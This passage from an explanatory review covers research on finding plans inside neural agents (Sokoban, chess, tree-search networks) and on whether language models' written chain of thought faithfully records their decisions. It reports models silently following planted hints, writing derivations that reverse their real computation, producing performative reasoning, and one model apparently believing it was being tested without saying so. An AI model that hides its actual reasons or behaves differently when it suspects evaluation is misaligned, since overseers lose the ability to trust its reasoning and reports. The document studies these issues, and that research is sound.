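This method gets around the missing answer key, but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle come to use phrases that mean something different to a human reader, or add false details that don't harm the reconstruction. The researchers did find that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then checked these findings with other methods.

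Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to produce example texts instead of descriptions. It takes a pattern of activity, *d*, and writes text that should produce a similar pattern, *a*, in the original model. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (d · a) / (|d| |a|)

A score of 1 means that the patterns point in the same direction. Anyone with access to the original model can check an example by running the text through it, which isn't possible with a description. The examples activated 89 per cent of a set of features that Feng had kept out of training. But a person still has to work out what the examples have in common. Texts about Houston, Dallas and Austin could be examples of Texas, large cities or the American South.

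Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. A decision trace would need intermediate results like these, such as "Texas" when a model reasons from "Dallas" to "Austin".

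Still, each translation describes only one moment. If the text for a middle layer mentions Texas, that information is probably present, but as with a probe, the answer may not depend on it. To get a sequence, researchers would have to translate the activity at several points and change it at each one to see what effect that has. Lindsey reports that translation is proving tractable, but his team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

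## Have researchers found step-by-step plans inside neural agents?

Researchers have found plans in a few networks that play games or solve puzzles. The most detailed case is a small network that plays Sokoban, in which they have identified the numbers that hold the planned route and the weights that build it. They have also found evidence of planning in a much larger chess network, but they know less about how the planning works.

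### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. During training, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

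The network follows a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The three layers run in order, and the sequence runs three times before each move, which makes nine rounds. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so a plan can build up over several moves. In each round, a layer updates every square from its immediate neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels.

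The network has no built-in search procedure or model of what a push does. Guez's group suspected that it had learned to plan anyway, partly because it performs better when given extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues confirmed this benefit in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), where running the network six times on the opening position before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent.

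### Finding the plan with probes

Extra time could help for other reasons, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of a network of this design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own steps. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information.

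When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends, and some changed after running into an obstacle.

The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of levels, respectively.

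Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on ordinary hard levels with a separately trained network. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Their results also show why a probe's accuracy isn't enough. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the box probe scored 86.4 and the agent probe a respectable 72.3. But when the researchers edited the network's activity to change what the probes read, the agent's action changed to match in 82.5 per cent of cases for the box probe and only 20.7 per cent for the agent probe. (They counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.)

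In the same study, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points with every step. It probably does this because its plan isn't ready yet. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the network run six times before its first move removed about three quarters of the early circles.

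### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand instead of using probes, and found that many correspond to a single direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

The last column of the table shows how often the researchers could change the agent's action by editing the channels according to their labels. They tested this on 10,000 moves.

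| Channels | Number | What a high value marks | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | Not reported separately |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
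| Next action, on every square | 4 | The same move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not reported |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify | Not reported |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is nearly the same as editing the action. The 86.3 per cent for the box-movement channels is better evidence of a plan, because these channels also represent pushes many steps away. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

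Some directions have separate channels for the near and the distant future. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across the same square later, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is visible in single channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the planning method from the kernels that connect them:

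1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets on the board. They create short path segments that lead away from each box and towards each target.
2. Other kernels extend each segment by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a segment usually turns only when something blocks it.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend a segment also carry these values back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
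4. If short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they suppress one another until only the strongest remains.
5. The finished box route passes to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current position.

In this made-up level, B is a box, T is a target, # is a wall, and each arrow marks a high value for that direction. The plus sign means "right" and "down" are both active. The drawing leaves out where the agent has to stand.

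```
Level      Start      Extend     Prune
B . .      + . .      + > v      > > v
. # .      . # v      v # v      . # v
. # T      . # T      > # T      . # T
```

In the third drawing, the route down the left-hand side has turned right and hit the wall. A negative value spreads back up that column and weakens "down" at the box, and "right" then suppresses what remains of "down". Meanwhile, the segment from the box has met the segment from the target, which completes the route.

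Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a larger level with a dead end. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network kept to the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. Then, across 512 levels, they collected cases in which a planned push had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The same change preserved the planned push in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

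### How this compares with Soar's search

| Part of the search | Soar agent looking ahead | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing options | Rules propose named operators for the current state | Kernels activate directions near boxes and targets, and at the ends of segments |
| Looking ahead | The agent applies one operator at a time to an imagined copy of the state | Many segments grow at once, without a copy of the whole board |
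| Leaving a dead end | A failed operator gets a "reject" preference, and the agent tries another | Negative values erase part of the segment, and another direction takes over |
| Choosing | A fixed procedure applies the preferences | Competing directions suppress one another |

The resemblance is close enough to call the network's process a kind of search, though not the kind in which an agent completes several plans and picks the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each whole plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans in that way. The later findings fit this conclusion, because parts of routes compete square by square.

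The two kinds of agent also handle equally good options differently. Soar either reaches an impasse or records that the options are indifferent. In the Sokoban network, slightly stronger self-reinforcing weights for some directions break the tie. The true reason the network goes down rather than right may be that its "down" weights are larger.

The agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route, but it doesn't appear to compare lengths. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes already in its channels, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one still stopped two short, it took the shorter one. The agent normally takes a short route because the route's segments meet sooner, and nothing in the channels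 appears to measure length. "It took this route because it was shorter" would therefore be an unfaithful explanation, even though it is plausible and would usually predict the right move.

### How well the account holds up

In the study's broadest test, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous values to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes any plan stored in the channel but preserves its immediate response to the board.

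| Channels erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the number of channels affected doesn't fully explain why the first test did more harm. The path channels clearly hold most of the long-term information, but the 10.5 per cent drop shows that the other channels matter too.

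The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. With a substitute output stage, the network can handle boards bigger than those it trained on, but it fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the planned route fades from its channels as the route gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, it solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. A description that correctly identifies how to fix a problem in a new situation is more likely to be true than one that only fits past behaviour.

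To check whether this was specific to one network, the researchers examined four others that were trained independently. An automatic labelling method found short-term and long-term path channels in all four. All four also had the kernels that extend routes, and most showed the pattern of mutual suppression. This is good evidence that training tends to produce the same structure, but the researchers did not repeat the erasing and editing experiments on these networks. The labelling method is also imperfect, scoring 73.7 out of 100 on the original network when compared with the hand labels for box and agent channels.

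There are other gaps besides the 21 unlabelled channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody has explained how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Someone with a recording of the channels could therefore explain many of the agent's pushes step by step, along with routes it abandoned, but not the whole solution.

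### A transformer that works backwards

In a transformer trained on a simpler task, the computation matches the steps even more neatly. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, gave a six-layer network the links of a 16-node tree in shuffled order. The network had to write out the path from the root to a given end point, one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

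Here is a smaller tree, with node 1 as the root and node 6 as the goal:

```
      1
     / \
    2   3
   / \
  4   5
     / \
    6   7
```

The first layer attaches each node to its parent and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. Each later layer climbs one level. The second layer moves from 6 to its parent, 5, the third from 5 to 2, and the fourth from 2 to 1. Since 1 is the current node, the next step is 2. The network writes 2 and repeats the process to find the next node.

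Researchers in symbolic AI call this method backward chaining, and MYCIN used it too. The network writes the path from root to goal but works it out in reverse, starting from the goal.

To test their account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the output of one layer between trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer only finds that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well with the swap as without it.

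The network can climb at most five steps from one node because only five layers can climb. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. Disrupting those positions had no effect on performance for paths of up to four steps and little effect at five, but considerably harmed performance on longer paths.

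The network also has a simpler fallback, which is to favour any child of the current node that has children of its own, since a dead end is unlikely to lead to a distant goal. The same output can therefore come from a worked-out path or an informed guess, and a faithful explanation would have to establish which.

### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike Brinkmann's network, which was trained for research, Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that its developers built to win. It normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers and has 109 million parameters, roughly 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares,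 which makes it easier to study.

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count moves by both sides, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

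They tested this by patching in values for one square at a time from a slightly altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives to that move. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, even the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

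The researchers also found an attention head that seems to carry this information back to the first move. It often links the destination of the third move to that of the first. Cutting this link lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other links together. A probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

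These results show that Leela uses information about a later move when choosing the present one, but they come from selected positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, and they could not give a full account of Leela's method. The Sokoban researchers nearly did so for their agent.

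*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The fifth move often had a measurable effect. The seventh seems to be near the limit, because a probe identified its destination poorly, though better than on an untrained network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two lines that were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that both lines influenced its choice.

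But the effects depended heavily on the type of position. Some attention heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near, and others mattered more when it wasn't. Cruz could not rule out that the network was only recognising sophisticated patterns, not planning in a stronger sense.

### When the plan doesn't decide the move

A network can also compute the right line and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) sent the values from each of Leela's layers straight to its output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer did not. They call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 of them using a method similar to Jenner and colleagues'.

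Look-ahead was working in these puzzles, but it didn't determine the final choice. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead had failed and the middle layer had found the move by luck. The destination of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still identify that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

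The pattern of mistakes suggests that the network forgot the winning moves because it favoured safety. Most of those moves were checks or captures, and 87 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, yet the network usually played a quiet move. Its last layers put more weight on safety than the earlier ones. When the researchers pushed its activity away from guarding against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

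This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the error, but it may not fully explain it. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment also let the network solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than recover answers that the network had already found. With the adjustment, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it used to solve.

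Someone who looked only at the plan in a forgotten puzzle would predict the wrong move. Even when the two agree, the plan may not have caused the move. In the Sokoban network, the agent probe predicted the agent's steps fairly well from information that had little effect on them. In the tree network, a guess can produce the same answer as a worked-out path. A Soar trace can mislead similarly when an outside event cuts the deliberation short.

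The best test is to edit the plan in the situation at hand, but a failed edit can be hard to interpret. In a 2024 study of Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits to the plan often failed when following the edited plan would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Another part of the network may have overridden the edit, or the original plan may have survived on other squares, since the researchers edited only one.

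### What made these discoveries possible

All three networks had features that made them unusually easy to study. The Sokoban and chess networks keep separate numbers for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about a move. The tree network keeps its information at positions in a short, regular input. The Sokoban and tree networks are also small, with about 1.3 million and 1.2 million parameters. Because the tasks have fixed rules and clear goals, researchers could work out what a plan would probably contain. In Sokoban, for example, they could look for "the direction in which a box leaves this square". There is no such obvious starting point for studying an agent that books travel or writes software.

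Bush and colleagues did find evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in a similar network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The work also took a lot of human judgement, since researchers labelled every Sokoban channel by eye and sorted chess attention heads by looking at which squares they linked. AI may reduce this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form plans. The agents had no access to the published answers or the web. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' study. They did best at reading information with probes, and were weaker at explaining how the network builds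 its plans and at changing those plans. They also missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. Du and Chung made the task easier by supplying the research question and a network already known to plan.

The evidence for larger agents is more fragmentary so far. The rhyming experiment on Claude Haiku shows that a language model can choose a later word in advance, but a single word is a much simpler plan than a route for four boxes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for hidden planning in language models by making small changes to their internal activity. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) examines how language-model agents use their layers over long tasks, including whether tool use and error correction make them use more of those layers. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a general gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they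 do it. The Sokoban work took several years and still left 21 of 96 channels without a label.

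## Is a language model's written reasoning a trace of its decisions?

Researchers needed years to find the plan inside the Sokoban network, but a language-model agent writes what looks like a plan in plain English before it acts. If this text, called the chain of thought, correctly describes how the model chose its action, it is the decision trace that neural agents otherwise lack.

### What the software records and what the model writes

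A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a task, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to search a website or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model then reads everything so far and repeats these steps until it has finished the task.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to book the cheapest morning flight to Oslo:

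| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The task is to compare Friday's morning flights by price | Model |
| Tool call | Search for flights to Oslo, Friday, arriving before noon | Model writes it, software runs it |
| Observation | Flight A, £90, one stop; flight B, £110, direct | Software |
| Reasoning | Flight A is cheaper, so it fits the request | Model |
| Tool call | Book flight A | Model writes it, software runs it |

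The action log consists of the tool calls and observations. The software records these as it handles them, so the log doesn't depend on how well the model can describe itself. The software can also save the model's reasoning word for word, but this proves only that the model wrote it. The model may have booked flight A because it was cheaper, or because it tends to book whichever flight is listed first, and the record would look the same either way.

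### The text as working memory

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the state of a reasoning model at step *t* as the prompt *x* followed by all the reasoning steps so far:

s_t = x ∘ a₁ ∘ … ∘ a_{t−1}

where ∘ means joining two pieces of text. As Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a language model takes in its own reasoning as input, so there is no clear line between what goes in and what comes out. In this respect the text resembles Soar's working memory, where one step leaves information for later steps to use.

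Soar's fixed decision procedure can't select "book flight A" if a rule prohibits it. But a language model can write that flight A is ruled out and then book it, because only its learned weights determine how that sentence affects its next tool call.

Still, the model reads its written reasoning as input. The same model given the same text will assign the same probabilities to the next word, so an engineer can rerun the agent from any point in its reasoning, much as Debrief reran decisions from a saved state. But a person who reads the text can't tell which parts will affect the next action. Du and colleagues cite a proposal to regard the text as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader.

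### Why some reasoning may have to pass through the text

A language model can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before it produces the next word, just as the tree-searching transformer could climb only five levels from one node. When the model writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there. A computation with many such steps may therefore have to pass through the text, which would make the text part of the process that produces the answer.

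An experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports this argument. METR gave three models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B) mathematics problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

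METR also measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing anything. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by reasoning in writing, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result depends on a fairly lenient definition, which METR calls relaxed faithfulness. A model passes if it writes out the main steps from the clue to the answer, even if it lies about where the numbers came from. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The models also tended to ignore the clues, so METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make them use them, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. The experiment is good evidence that models write out hard intermediate work, but weaker evidence that they will write down why they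 did it.

### Hints that change the answer but not the text

The best-known evidence against treating written reasoning as a trace comes from planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete. They rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often chose that position for the next question too, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also didn't mention position when they explained their choice of stockings.

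According to a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this design rules out the possibility that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer, because the answers changed with a feature that the reasoning never mentioned. The reasoning could still have had some influence on the answers.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length, adding a sentence such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

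A language model's written steps can reverse the order of its computation. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey's team at Anthropic in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had started from 4 and worked backward to 0.8, so a reader of the derivation would wrongly think that the answer depended on the cosine.

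Similar problems occur without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. Models also corrected earlier mistakes without saying so. For example, a model might calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13. Anyone who followed the written steps exactly would get a different answer from the model's.

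Which text people read also matters. A reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought before a separate answer for the user. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open models, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them in 95.5 per cent of its reasoning texts and 72.5 per cent of its answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts, but the gap for GPT-OSS is too large to be a counting error. A user who asks the flight agent for its reasons and sees only the final message may therefore miss information that the agent wrote in its chain of thought.

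### Cutting the reasoning short

Another approach is to change the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged about four sentences, far shorter than that of current models. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

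In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent instead of 7.2. Since 6 wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67.

The table gives results for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 would mean that the change never affected the answer.

| Questions | Cutting the text short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
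|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra problems, but on fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in three sets of science questions. On the logic problems, the reasoning affected the answers without improving them much.

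Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text might help for reasons other than its apparent meaning. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve, so the extra computing time was not enough by itself. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the wording didn't carry hidden information. The result with dots doesn't hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use meaningless filler words solved problems that they had previously failed.

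*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied similar tests to newer reasoning models in several languages. Removing the last part of the reasoning generally disrupted answers less than inserting a wrong final value, which the models often copied. The copying shows that the models read the text, but not that they would have relied on the original value, since they might have reached their original answer without it. Cutting the text short is a better test of that reliance, although a model may recompute the missing part, much as the eight-puzzle agent falls back on look-ahead when it loses a rule.

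### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

If a model already knows its answer, the rest of its reasoning may be for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning, and looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

1. A probe read the model's internal activity up to that point.
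2. The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
3. A second language model read the text so far and said which answer it indicated, if any.

If the first two methods predict the answer well before the third does, the model has information about its answer that it hasn't yet written down.

On exam questions that mostly test recall (MMLU-Redux), the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the first words, while the reader of the text needed much longer. On difficult graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise. A value near 0 means that the answer becomes readable from the text about as fast as from the network.

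| Model | Recall questions | Difficult science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with over 90 per cent confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A comparable Soar agent would have a chunk that supplied the answer at once, but would still print the old substate reasoning.

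Another example shows why it is hard to measure whether a model has settled on an answer. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was right for version 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about version 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the model had checked and found no error, its text would have looked performative in hindsight. Some of the reasoning that follows a confident answer may therefore be a real check that could have changed the answer.

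Phrases that suggest a change of mind, such as "wait" or "aha", are also informative, but less so than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, these phrases occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. But in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, they made up 2 per cent of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 per cent otherwise. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the phrase came before or after the internal change.

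Their probe does have a practical use. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on the recall questions and wrote 68 per cent fewer words, so most of its usual text evidently wasn't needed to get the answer.

### Which steps carry weight?

Three studies from September 2026 examine reasoning more closely, and each has a different idea of what makes it matter.

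Du and colleagues measure a step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. They rerun the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after, and compare how often it reaches that answer. They call this difference the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. They count a step as consequential if they are at least 95 per cent sure that it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

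The experiments used mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the smallest model, with its long reasoning mode off, about 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential. These steps can be hard to recognise. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in very similar words, that its work might contain an error. The first remark had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

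Du and colleagues then had language models pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone. The best model without training for this task scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for it reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on solutions with correct ones. Clear writing is therefore a poor guide to which steps mattered, particularly when the model got the answer right.

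The researchers used the same method to study hints, showing one model 100 stories about moral conflicts with or without a hint about who was to blame. The hint raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37 to 95 per cent. At least one reasoning step was consequential in 58 per cent of responses without the hint and 15 per cent with it. The hint had mostly fixed the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that acknowledged the hint might have made no difference to the answer.

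But a step with no advantage can still be necessary, so the small number of consequential steps doesn't mean that the other 98 per cent are unnecessary. If a model would always write the same correct intermediate result, adding it doesn't change the expected outcome, although the answer may depend on it, as Du and colleagues recognise. Applied to the eight-puzzle agent, their measure would give some credit to the random choice between two equally rated moves, because that choice determined whether the solution took five moves or nine. It would give none to the look-ahead that found the moves equal, because the agent would do the same look-ahead on every rerun.

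*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether a model's answer uses the content of each written step. The models look up chains of facts about invented names. For example, a prompt might state that Miv's teacher is Dask, Dask's neighbour is Polu and Renn's neighbour is Zib, then ask for the neighbour of Miv's teacher. The model writes "Dask" as step 1 and answers "Polu". If the answer uses the content of step 1, replacing the model's internal activity at the word "Dask" with activity from a run in which it wrote "Renn" should change the answer to "Zib".

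In Qwen3-4B, the swap changed the answer to the predicted name in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for a swap at a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt in the same way did so in 83 per cent of cases, so the written steps affected the answer nearly as much as the facts did. This is some of the strongest evidence that written reasoning can be part of the computation.

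Editing the word in the text instead of the activity changed the answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, by 20 points on the shortest chains and about 7 on the longest. But part of the gap might arise because they made the swap at the eighth layer. The first seven layers still held the original word, and the model could have used it, whereas editing the text leaves no such trace. They mention that the model has different information in the two tests, but don't try to separate the explanations. The prompt also told the models to write out every step in a set format, which an agent that books flights wouldn't normally do.

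Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use features like those in the attribution graphs described earlier to compare the concepts a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses after reasoning. They find the features that are active in both cases at the point where the model gives its answer, remove them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They test five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

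Removing the shared features usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. For Qwen3-8B, the probability fell by an average of 0.92 on easy science questions and 0.64 on logic problems, but only 0.17 on school mathematics. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect, since high overlap made a large effect only 8 per cent more likely. Some of the features that mattered did not correspond to anything the model had written.

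Wang and colleagues treat a large fall in probability as a sign of faithfulness, but such a fall doesn't show that the written steps affected the answer. They tested only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. A model that already knew the answer and wrote reasoning it didn't use could still get a high score, because it would rely on the same concepts both times. The highest scores came from easy science questions, where Lanham and colleagues found that an older model depended on its reasoning least. The study shows that reasoning and direct answers often share a basis, but it doesn't show whether the text is a trace of the model's decisions.

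Unlike backtracing in Soar, none of these three methods shows how the steps depend on each other. A method from Wei and colleagues comes closer. It removes one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write each later sentence. This produces a table of which sentences influence which, so an engineer could check whether "book flight A" depends on the sentence about price. The table describes how the model responds to its own text, but not the internal process behind that response.

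### Four requirements for an explanation

Barez and colleagues set out the most detailed argument against accepting a chain of thought as an explanation. They list four requirements, which the flight agent can illustrate:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the flight agent |
|---|---|
| Causal relevance | If the step "flight A is cheaper" were reversed, the booking would change |
| Causal dependence | The booking results from the written steps and not from something else, such as the order of the list |
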